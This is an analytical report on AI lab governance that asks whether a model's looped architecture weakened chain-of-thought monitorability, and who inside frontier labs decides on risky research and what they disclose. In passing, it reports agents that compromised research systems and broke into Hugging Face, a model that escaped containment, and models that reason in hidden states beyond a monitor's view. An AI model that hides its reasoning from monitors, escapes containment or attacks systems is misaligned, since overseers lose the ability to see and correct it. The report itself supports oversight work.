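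There is no direct evidence that Astra works this way, and statements from OpenAI's staff suggest that it does not. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness for recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, said the company was not using neuralese models. Knowing the length of the longest hidden path over a full answer would remove the ambiguity.

OpenAI says in the card that it is confident that changes in architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It gives no similar assurance about Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, which extra depth would most directly increase. Tomek Korbak, who studies monitorability at OpenAI, made a broader claim on social media, writing that the company believes the decline came from a jump in intelligence, and not from architecture or direct training pressure on the reasoning.

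### The case against taking even a small step

Greenblatt worried mainly about what the technique could lead to. He thought the reported amount of recurrence looked limited and that Astra would still need written reasoning, though less than before. But a natural next step would be to add more passes, until a model did nearly all its reasoning in hidden states.

He had recently helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, where investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. If the agents had reasoned in hidden states, investigators would have had a much harder time working out what they were trying to do. Alex Mallen, another safety researcher, added that such agents would probably come to use concepts people do not understand, and that companies would then have to give up a lot to return to models that think in ordinary language.

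A small step can also weaken the norm against hidden recurrence. Companies and outsiders can easily understand a rule that forbids it, but a rule that allows a little needs an agreed limit, and none exists. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI could now increase recurrence massively. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but thought there was a serious risk of a slide towards many loops.

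This argument holds even if Pachocki is right about Astra. It depends on whether other labs treat Astra as permission, and they have a strong incentive to do so. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. *SMELT* estimated a far smaller saving, but even that would be worth a lot to a frontier lab.

### The case that looping is ordinary

Raschka replies that looping adds hidden computation before the next word just as ordinary layers do, and does not by itself stop a model from writing out its reasoning. Developers have built deeper models for years without causing this kind of alarm. He also thinks Astra's performance comes mainly from better training methods and data. If so, a similar model without loops would probably also have written shorter reasoning and been harder to monitor.

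By the same logic, equal depth should cause equal concern. A model that runs 32 layers twice has the same depth as one that runs 64 different layers once, so there is no obvious reason to ban the first and allow the second. The looped model may even be slightly easier to study, because its second pass reuses the same weights, which limits what it can learn to do there. In small looped models, researchers have also turned the internal state after each pass into a word, though a word per pass reveals much less than a written explanation.

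The best reply is that a looped model is much easier to deepen. To double the depth of an ordinary model, a lab has to train a larger network, which is slower and more expensive. With some looped designs, the lab can train mostly with a few passes and then run the model with many more. A lab under pressure from a rival could therefore increase hidden reasoning without a new training run, and outsiders might not notice.

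How much this matters depends on whether extra passes keep improving results. In the 3.5-billion-parameter research model that Raschka describes, results on a test of common sense levelled off after about eight passes, while mathematics and programming benefited from more. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes, partly because more made training less stable. Labs will have little reason to add many passes if frontier models behave like Nanbeige. A limit agreed now would matter much more if frontier models benefit from extra passes as the research model did in mathematics, because labs would then be strongly tempted to add them.

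Some people at OpenAI question whether readable reasoning should be a principle. Achiam called it too fragile to be a backstop for long-term safety and thinks plans that depend on it are doomed. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that expecting a useful tool to fail eventually is no reason to break it early, especially without a replacement. Achiam's argument is a good reason to invest in other methods, but Shavit's is the better guide for now because OpenAI still relies heavily on reading the chain of thought.

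### What evidence would show the architecture's share

OpenAI could test the effect directly by training three small models on the same data with the same RL. One would have 30 layers, another would have 30 layers and run them twice, and the third would have 60 different layers. If both deeper models were harder to monitor than the shallow one at equal overall ability, depth would be the likely cause. If only the looped model were harder to monitor, looping would be the problem. If all three were about the same, Pachocki's explanation would look much stronger. The result might not hold at Astra's scale, so OpenAI would want to repeat the test at several sizes.

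One finding in the card already supports OpenAI. Astra's control over its chain of thought rose during RL while its architecture presumably stayed the same, so something in the RL must have contributed. The architecture could still have affected how much the model learned from RL, so the three models would need the same RL.

Mowshowitz thinks general progress cannot explain the whole decline. Given Astra's overall ability, he would have expected it to solve problems of 5 to 9 minutes without writing, instead of 30.9. On a logarithmic scale, that range would account for between 15% and 43% of the rise from Sol's 3.6 minutes. The rest could come from looping, from changes in training, or from test problems that Astra had already seen. He also points out that OpenAI's explanation would be worse news than an architectural one, because a lab can leave out a loop much more easily than it can give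 up general progress.

The post on cache sharing describes an outside test that supports the same conclusion. Its author gave models long chains of simple calculations and allowed no written reasoning. Astra handled chains about four times as long as Sol could, and about seven times as long as GPT-4 could. Astra could sometimes guess the answer without doing every step, so the author changed the operations to prevent this. Astra still outperformed the other models by roughly a factor of three. Those problems were new, so Astra is unlikely to have done better because it had seen them before. But either better pretraining or a deeper architecture could explain the result.

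Redwood Research proposes a way for outsiders to narrow this down. An independent evaluator would compare how much a new method raises a model's ability without written reasoning with how much it raises overall ability. Looping would be a special concern for monitoring if it raised ability without written reasoning much more than expected from past progress. Evaluators could also verify a model's opaque serial depth without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees who know it and giving staff a way to report false statements. OpenAI could report the depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, which would reveal less about its design.

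### Applying the 2025 paper's advice

Pachocki and Greenblatt both co-authored *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, as did Kokotajlo, Nanda and Shlegeris. Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, was one of its two lead authors. The paper named architectures that reason in hidden states as a threat to monitoring, and it made recommendations that we can compare with what OpenAI did.

| Recommendation | Result | Evidence from Astra |
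|---|---|---|
| Develop effective tests of monitorability | Met | OpenAI built a set of tests, released most of it and added new ones for Astra |
| Publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards | Met | The card reports the decline in detail and includes outside findings |
| Use monitorability in training and deployment decisions | Partly met | OpenAI weighed the decline against better alignment before release, but its effect on training is unknown |
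| Consider whether to proceed with an architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and document the decision | Unknown | The card's discussion of monitorability does not explain any decision about looping |
| Consider an earlier saved copy if monitorability falls during training | Unknown | OpenAI has not said whether it considered one |

The paper's exception for supervising a model's reasoning to improve its alignment does not cover Astra, because OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning. Astra's better alignment and lower monitorability may have separate causes, in which case OpenAI could try to keep the better alignment without the loss of monitorability.

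An earlier saved copy might have had less control over its chain of thought, since that control grew during RL. It would probably also have been less capable, and perhaps less aligned, because OpenAI also trains for alignment during RL. OpenAI could reasonably have preferred the final model, but outsiders cannot check that judgement without results from the earlier copies.

OpenAI also says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. This commitment would bring OpenAI closer to meeting the third recommendation, but OpenAI does not specify the limit in the card.

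The advice on architecture is harder to apply. Read literally, it covers designs that lack a monitorable chain of thought, and Astra still has one that people can mostly follow, so OpenAI can argue that it had nothing to document. But the paper also recommends more generally that developers consider how their decisions affect monitoring, and OpenAI's choice to limit a technique for that reason seems to be such a decision. OpenAI may have told European regulators more, since, as Constantin notes, developers file this kind of report with the AI Office under the EU's code of practice. It could have told the public, in a short statement in the card, whether Astra uses looping, what limit it set and why, and who approved that limit.

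## Settling who inside the lab decides and what they disclose

OpenAI's staff say the company limited looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible, but OpenAI has not named the person or group that set the limit. This makes it hard to judge how long the limit will last. If the chief scientist can raise it alone, it will last only as long as that person supports it, whereas a change that needs the board's agreement would take longer and leave a record.

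### Who has power over research

Several people at a frontier lab share the power to choose which capabilities to research. The chief executive sets the company's main goals, appoints senior staff and decides how much to spend on research. The chief scientist chooses between broad directions, such as automated AI research and mathematics, and research leads turn those directions into projects. Managers who allocate computing power then decide which projects can run and how large they can be.

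Suppose a researcher thinks looping would make the next model cheaper to train. A research lead might approve a pilot on 50 chips without asking anyone. A larger test on 2,000 chips takes capacity from other teams, so the managers who allocate computing power have to agree. The final run could occupy most of a data centre, and the chief scientist and chief executive would have to approve it. A safety committee that first sees the model shortly before release has no say in any of these three decisions.

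Safety committees and boards can influence research only if they hear about a project in time and have the power to change it. The table compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published about these powers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A forum approves releases; the safety framework names nobody |
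| Who else can intervene | The board can reverse a decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in one case | The framework does not specify |
| What starts a review | A planned release, a large advance in internal agents, or a forecast of severe risk during development | A report every three to six months, or an internal model with significantly greater risks | A release, or high-risk internal use of a model that has reached a listed level |
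| Power over research direction | Advice on long-term changes and investments | Approval of "relevant" development decisions | Advice from a council that reviews research |

### OpenAI's advisers and its board

The Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's main internal check, reviews test results and safeguards, then recommends what to do. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, chooses the chair and makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the members cannot block a release by withholding their advice.

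The group mostly reviews models, not research plans. One clause also lets it recommend longer-term changes or investments that upcoming models will need to keep risks acceptable. The group could therefore advise against a new architecture or ask for more spending on interpretability, but leadership could decline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, is narrower. It applies to models OpenAI has released, and to internal models only in some cases where they might get around oversight.

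The board of the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has more power. The Foundation says the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across the whole company, and OpenAI (2025) says the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The Preparedness Framework also allows the board to order a different course of action, which could include stopping a line of research.

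The terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring support the board's independence. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from the company. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. A director could reasonably argue that choosing a less readable architecture is a safety decision, but would have to know about the choice, and the framework gives the committee only "visibility into processes" and the right to ask for reports.

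The committee's membership has also changed. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, its members included the new chief scientist, Pachocki, and the head of security, Matt Knight, according to Carrier Management (2024). Both would have been overseeing their own work. The computer scientist Zico Kolter now chairs the committee, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has joined it. Unlike many directors, Christiano could recognise a risky training method from a technical description.

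Below the board, OpenAI has divided responsibility for severe risks by subject. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this and says separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Specialist leaders may understand their subjects better, but a method that makes reasoning harder to read weakens a safeguard in all three areas. Unless Jain or someone else is responsible for monitorability, each leader could assume that another is dealing with it.

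### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the company's safety policy, which requires the officer's approval for relevant development and deployment decisions. The officer must also review major contracts and see that safety work has enough resources. OpenAI's advisory group has no comparable power of approval. However, Anthropic's policy does not define which development decisions are relevant, and the officer works for the company whose plans he or she would have to refuse.

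The officer and the chief executive also approve Anthropic's Risk Reports, which explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. These reports cover released models and internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. They automatically cover any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model is significantly riskier, so a decision to hand research over to agents would appear in a report, but possibly after the agents had started. The next Risk Report must then explain how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. This gives managers a reason to decide carefully, but they do not have to explain why they trained the model for autonomous research.

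The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. The company briefs them regularly, including on model training. They can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and they must approve the reviewers. Usually, though, they and the board receive a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it.

The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk. GovAI notes that both the board and the trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models. This trigger is well chosen because any lab can use that claim to justify keeping up with its rivals. For example, a lab might say that latent reasoning is coming anyway, so adopting it changes little. Under Anthropic's policy, the trustees would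 get to vote on that argument only once it appeared in a Risk Report, and the company might already have trained the model by then.

### DeepMind's councils

On paper, the body that covers research most broadly is Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council. It evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The council can therefore review a project before it has produced a model. But the company says the council advises and works with research and product teams, and mentions no power to stop a project. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, works on extreme risks from future systems.

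Google (2026) also lists a Launch Review forum, which approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council, which brings together Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. The council could be a good place to settle a dispute over research direction, since its members control the company's money, but Google does not say whether the council makes such decisions.

None of these bodies is named in the company's safety framework. Google DeepMind leaves decisions about acceptable risk to "the appropriate governance function" and describes its governance structure in one paragraph. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. Researchers inside the company may know whom to ask, but outsiders cannot tell who would be answerable if DeepMind adopted a method that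 made its models much harder to monitor.

### Staff who object or leave

Researchers are often the first to know about a risky method, and all three labs depend on people who could easily find another job. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, and at least one executive who can receive these reports does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. A complaint about the officer can go to a board member. The company also promises that no contract will stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. At OpenAI, any employee can report a possible breach of the Preparedness Framework, or ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation.

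These channels work best when a manager has broken a rule. A researcher who thinks the lab should not build looped models has no breach to report if the policy allows them. The researcher can argue with managers, refuse to work on the project, or appeal to the public, as more than a thousand employees did when they signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development. Resigning may draw attention to the problem, but the lab also loses someone who understood it. A lab could keep more of this knowledge by letting staff send the board written objections to research choices that are legal and permitted, and by requiring a written answer.

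### The Superalignment team's computing budget

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

The team lasted less than a year. Carrier Management reports that OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 and moved some members to other groups. Sutskever and Leike left the company the same month. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI did not publish how much the team had received, so outsiders cannot work out whether the amount fell short, or by how much.

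The promise had a weakness even if OpenAI meant to keep it, because it reserved a share of the computing power the company had in 2023. Frontier labs add computing power very quickly, so a lab could keep such a promise while safety research fell to a tiny share of its computing power. If a lab starts with 100 units, reserves 20 for safety research and triples its total every year, the reserved share falls from 20% to 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three.

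The team also lacked control over the computing power it was promised, because it had neither its own chips nor a way to appeal if managers refused a request. When two teams want the same chips in the same week, the managers who run the schedule decide who waits. A product team with a launch date can usually show them the harm a delay would cause, while a safety team studying a future danger often cannot. Having the chief scientist as a leader should have helped, but that protection, unlike a written right, ends when the leader leaves.

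OpenAI now also uses a lot of computing power to monitor its models for safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference it covers. The company requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the computing power needed grows with the amount of training and evaluation. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI also gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to its more secure research environments.

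Both changes fix part of what was wrong with the 2023 promise. But monitoring is meant to catch problems in models the lab has already decided to train, while the Superalignment team was supposed to develop methods for models that did not exist yet. Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks reserves computing power for developing such methods. The Preparedness Framework makes the chief executive, or a delegate, responsible for funding safeguards, so leadership still decides the amount each time.

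### Whether people still set the priorities

All these arrangements assume that people choose what a lab works on. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that "People still set our research priorities". It said people also judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, but it did not say which people. As evidence, it reported that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced.

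OpenAI sorted the agents' work using a classification from Epoch AI, in which the "Decide" phase covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. The share of planning is useful evidence that researchers were not asking agents for many long strategy documents. It is weaker evidence about who makes the decisions, because a decision takes very few words. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens of code and analysis, then 200 tokens recommending which of five experiments to continue, planning is 0.2% of its output. If the researcher always accepts the recommendation, the agent has in effect chosen the experiment.

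Agents can also influence priorities without recommending anything. A manager who reads ten agent-written summaries may fund the project whose summary sounds most promising. OpenAI would count the summaries as analysis or communication, and a person would still make the final decision. The planning share could therefore stay tiny while people gradually lost the ability to judge the options for themselves.

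A lab could test whether an agent's recommendations sway managers' decisions about which projects to continue. For 100 of 200 decisions, chosen at random, the manager would record a choice before seeing the agent's recommendation. For the other 100, the manager would see the recommendation first. If managers agree with the agent 60% of the time in the first group and 95% in the second, the recommendations are changing many of their decisions. That might be fine if the agent's choices turn out better, but the lab could no longer treat the manager's approval as an independent check.

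The lab could also record who first proposed each project and how much computing power it received. If agents proposed 5% of projects in January and 40% in December, and those projects used half of the lab's research computing power, people would have given up much of their influence over research direction, regardless of the planning share. Another warning sign would be managers who approve plans faster than they could have read them, or who cannot explain a project without asking an agent.

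OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) lists finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop as one of the company's goals. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Someone would have to choose those limits and apply them to research plans, which would be difficult for leaders who depended on AI agents to explain the plans.

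### Leaving the decision to research leaders

A lab can trust its research leaders to decide which capabilities to research. They understand the methods better than anyone else, and they can approve a small experiment in minutes. Most experiments pose no special risk, so formally reviewing each one would waste a lot of time. A good research leader may also drop a risky idea before a committee would have heard of it.

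This arrangement fails when the leader's success depends on the capability that creates the risk. Someone hired to make models reason more cheaply will naturally notice the savings from hidden reasoning more than the loss of monitoring. The leader may also approve a series of small changes that nobody would have accepted all at once.

This failure leaves few records, since a leader who decides alone has little reason to write anything down. The clearest sign is that nobody can name a project the lab has changed or stopped for safety reasons. Safety staff may also learn about a new method only when they test the finished model. A lab could make such failures easier to spot by asking research leaders for a one-page explanation whenever a method weakens a safeguard the lab relies on.

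### Reviewing safety before scaling up

A lab can let researchers run pilots freely and require a safety review before a large run. The reviewers then have some evidence from the pilots, and the lab has not yet spent most of the money. OpenAI has been moving towards this. In August 2026 it put its largest planned RL run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the next month, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

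This would involve safety reviewers much earlier than a check before release. But it would still leave the choice of method to research leaders, unless the reviewers compared the planned run with alternatives. A lab could document convincingly that a looped model is safe enough to train without checking whether an ordinary model would do nearly as well and be easier to monitor.

Teams can also avoid a review that applies only to large runs. If the review starts at 10 units of computing power, a team might do five runs of 9 units each and come to the review with a finished design that it is reluctant to change. Many runs just below the limit would suggest that teams are doing this. Other warning signs are reviews that finish after training has started and conditions that the lab later waives.

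A lack of refusals is harder to interpret. Suppose 5% of proposals are bad enough to refuse and a perfect reviewer sees 40 proposals a year. The chance that none of the 40 is bad is 13%, so a year without a refusal is only weak evidence that the review is failing. For 80 proposals, the chance is below 2%. If there have still been no refusals by then, the lab should suspect that its reviewers are missing problems or feel unable to say no, unless teams now fix or withdraw bad proposals before the review.

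### Giving someone a veto

OpenAI's advisory group can recommend against a release, but it cannot stop one. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version of the framework, proposed requiring four groups to each sign off on a risky release or on continuing development past a checkpoint. Under the proposal, any of the four could also halt work in an emergency. The commentary compares the advisory group's position with that of the engineers who could advise against launching the space shuttle Challenger but not block it.

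A veto can work without being used, because a research leader who knows that the safety team can stop a project has a reason to consult the team early and change the design. OpenAI already has a narrow form of veto for emergencies. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule covers what a model does during a run, not whether the lab should have chosen the training method.

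Giving more groups a veto stops more bad projects but also blocks more good ones. If four groups each independently spot half of the bad projects, together they stop about 94% of them. If each also wrongly blocks 5% of good projects, together they block about 19%. Both figures would probably be lower in practice, because the groups would read the same documents and make some of the same mistakes. A lab that uses several vetoes should give each group its own evidence, or the extra reviews will cause delays without adding much protection.

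The commentary acknowledges that a company can easily ignore a veto it does not really want. A chief executive could replace a committee member who says no, or persuade the committee in private before it votes. People outside the committee might notice that members leave soon after a disagreement, or that the committee has never refused anything. The veto is safer if the board appoints the people who hold it and the executives they might overrule cannot remove them.

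A veto also does not determine what happens to the resources it frees. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI found that in the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the RL work it analysed fell by 59.2%, while that for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction limited work on the riskiest model, as OpenAI intended, but barely slowed the research programme as a whole.

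### Reserving a budget

The same figures suggest a reason for a lab to reserve computing power for safety research. When one team cannot use its chips, they quickly go to another, and without a rule set in advance, that will probably be whichever team has a project ready. A reserved budget would let a safety team plan work that takes years, such as interpretability tools for models that reason less in text, without having to defend it every month.

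The Superalignment promise shows what such a budget needs. The lab should set it as a share of current computing power and let the safety team control its own schedule. The team's chips should also be as good as other researchers', since 20% of the oldest hardware could be much less useful than 20% of the newest. An independent person, perhaps a board member, could settle disputes.

The board could see from the lab's compute records if safety research had been promised 20% of compute and received 12%, or if safety experiments waited three weeks for chips while others waited two days. Publishing safety's share each quarter would let outsiders see a shortfall too. The records would be less likely to reveal capability research relabelled as safety work, so a reviewer would have to look at what the projects produced.

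A reserved budget also doesn't constrain the rest of the lab. A team with 20% of the chips could show that a new architecture is dangerous while the lab kept using the other 80% to build it. The arrangements protect better in combination. For a looped architecture, research leaders could approve small pilots on their own authority, and the reserved budget could pay for independent tests of monitorability. Before the lab scaled up, a review would compare the results with those of an ordinary model. If monitorability fell below a minimum the lab had set in advance, the project would need the consent of someone outside research whom the chief executive could not dismiss. Most experiments would never reach that person, which is important if researchers are to accept the rule.

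### What Redwood Research wants labs to report

Most of these warning signs are visible only inside the lab. In September 2026 Redwood Research proposed three kinds of disclosure that would help outsiders judge how a lab trades performance against monitorability:

- **Architecture.** The lab would regularly report how much hidden reasoning its designs allow, using opaque serial depth or an equally informative measure. Ideally it would also say whether its agents can communicate in internal numbers, or store shared memories in them.
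- **Evidence about monitoring.** The lab would publish what it knows about how monitorability varies with architecture and training. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report to the public.
- **Policy.** The lab would explain which designs it considers risky, what evidence would persuade it that such a design is safe, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. It would publish any changes.

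The proposal covers general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes the lab may never release. Redwood would like outside reviews about every six months, and possibly an extra one when a new method greatly increases the opaque serial depth of a model near the frontier. For architecture, the lab would ideally publish the greatest opaque serial depth among models in real use and the depth of the models its staff use most.

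The most valuable part of this proposal is that it covers prototypes, because outsiders could comment while the lab could still easily drop a method. OpenAI would have had to report any unusual depth in Astra's prototypes once they were capable enough for the proposal to cover them. Researchers might then have discussed actual figures instead of arguing over a press report two days before the release.

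It is also the part that would expose the most trade secrets. Suppose a lab reports that its deepest model, once as deep as a well-known open model, is now three times that depth. Rivals would learn that the lab had found a reason to add depth, months before they could test the product. Knowing that an approach works can save them a lot of failed experiments, even if they don't learn how the lab kept training stable or which data it used. Redwood also wants labs to report how much they invest in risky architectures, and competitors could learn about their long-term plans from that.

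Redwood accepts that labs would have to share some intellectual property but thinks the public interest justifies it. The loss is probably acceptable for depth, especially if labs report only approximate figures. However, there is a real danger that news of a successful method would encourage others to copy it, the opposite of what Redwood wants. A lab could reduce this risk by giving outside experts the exact figures immediately and publishing rough ones a few months later, but this would also delay public debate.

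A lab gives away much less with the policy disclosure, since it can explain how it makes trade-offs without describing its latest design. This disclosure would also be the most useful to the lab's own staff. A researcher who objected to a new architecture could point to a published standard and ask whether the project met it. In California and New York, a lab that put the standard in its safety framework would be legally required to follow it.

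Existing reviews give outsiders some access, but they are not designed to answer Redwood's questions. Anthropic removes technical details of its training methods from its public Risk Reports but shares the full versions with at least 200 employees. It must commission an outside review, public or private, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. It must commission a public review when a report covers a model that has reached Anthropic's threshold for automated research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The reviewers see almost everything and can criticise the company publicly, but they may not reveal a model's architecture. They could warn that a design was hard to monitor, for example, but could not publish the model's depth.

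OpenAI began a pilot in November 2026 with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how they will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site at the company, and the rules for settling disputes and publishing results. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Verifying opaque serial depth would be a good early task for the assessors because OpenAI would not have to show them the architecture.

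## Making a limit on research hold

A lab that decides to limit work on a capability or avoid a training method still has employees who want to pursue it and the chips they would need. Its rivals may pursue it anyway. The best evidence about the problem inside a lab comes from OpenAI, which restricted its own research in the summer of 2026 and then published figures on how it used its computing power.

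### OpenAI's restrictions after July 2026

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down its container service, which provides the closed-off workspaces where models run code during training, after finding that agents had compromised its own research systems as well as breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI added significant restrictions when it restored the service, and computing power for RL dropped sharply while teams reworked their experiments to comply.

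The company also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI says staff restarted other research gradually, as they worked out whether each workload could safely resume. Most of the RL computing for Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safety and security measures.

On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI reports that Astra-class models' share of the chips fell by a further 59.2% in the following week, and that a 17.2% rise for other models offset about 85% of the fall.

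We can work out the change in the total from these percentages. If Astra-class models had been using *A* units and all other models *B* units, then 0.172*B* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*, so *B* was about 2.9 times *A*. The table applies this ratio to a starting total of 100 units.

| | Before the August limits | The following week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
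| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

The total fell by only about 2%. If OpenAI's main worry was that Astra might attack its networks, this was a good result, because the chips went to models OpenAI considered less dangerous. But if it had aimed to slow AI progress, the limit would have achieved very little. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that this happened inside a company that wanted its restriction to work.

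The July shutdown did reduce total RL computing, probably because so many teams depended on the same service. Researchers can switch models when one is restricted, but they can't easily stop using infrastructure that everyone shares. A lab that wants to slow its research as a whole would therefore do better to limit total computing power, or something else that every project needs.

The August figures cover only one week and some RL workloads, so they don't show what happened to pretraining. The starting point was also unusual, since OpenAI had already restricted its research in July. Some of the growth in other models' share may have come from teams recovering from the July shutdown, and that recovery would have happened without any limit on Astra. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution, and that researchers reported finding other uses for the chips.

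The figures also don't show what the extra computing power produced. Experiments on a smaller model might have led to a training method that later made Astra's successor more capable, or they might have improved OpenAI's monitors. When a lab imposes a limit, it can settle this in advance by deciding what will happen to the chips the limit frees. In the example above, it could reserve the 15.1 units for safety research or leave them idle, then check a month later that nobody had reassigned them.

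The summer's work did not solve the containment problem. OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model escaped a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

### How limits wear away

A team can also bring back a restricted method under another name, sometimes unintentionally. Suppose a lab decides not to use recurrent depth, and a year later a team proposes "layer sharing with adaptive computation", which also runs the same layers several times. The lab could catch this by checking whether a new project uses the old project's code or staff. Limiting the effect, for example by setting a maximum opaque serial depth, would be safer because the limit would apply whatever the method is called.

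Exceptions are harder to police because most are reasonable. Safety researchers may need to study the restricted method, and engineers may need it to reproduce a fault. If exceptions use 2% of a lab's research computing in the first month and grow by half each month, they will use more than 50% eight months later, though the early increases would look trivial. The lab can watch for this by tracking the total computing power used under exceptions and giving each exception an end date. If the same team keeps renewing its exception, the method has probably become part of its normal work.

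A lab can also bring back a method because it needs the money. Commercial pressure is difficult to prove, since managers will usually also have a technical reason for lifting a limit. It helps if, when adopting a limit, the lab writes down what evidence would justify lifting it. For a limit on hidden reasoning, the evidence might be that interpretability tools find 90% of deliberately planted problems. If the lab lifts the limit soon after a rival's launch and the tools still find only 60%, the reason was probably commercial.

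Anthropic faced this kind of pressure in November 2026. It had just gone public, and its shares had dipped below their initial price of $83. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, though he recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the need to balance safety against investors' demands. Amodei said the wait might grow over time.

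The effect of a wait depends on how much the new model would have helped. If the new model makes research *s* times faster, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. METR, which Anthropic had let assess its models and safety practices, found in November that AI was helping those models improve nearly twice as fast. If *s* is 2, a 14-day wait delays the next model by 7 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by 30 to 45. The real delays would probably be shorter because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, much as OpenAI's researchers used models other than Astra.

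Anthropic's other, larger step was to put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It said it would wait longer if its safety and security work fell short. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it had let the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. So a listed company can slow down voluntarily, at least for a few weeks, and use the time well, but it is much less certain that it would do so for a year while rivals released better models.

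### When one lab's restraint matters

The usual argument against a lab holding back alone is that other labs will develop the same capability, so the danger barely falls, while the lab that held back loses customers, researchers and influence on safety. Experts quoted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) say no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

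In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes how a successful lab can influence others. Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies usually become much more interested in the practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but admits that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

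Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve safety. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a lab can still influence others from second place. If so, a lab that falls slightly behind because of a safety limit loses only some of its influence.

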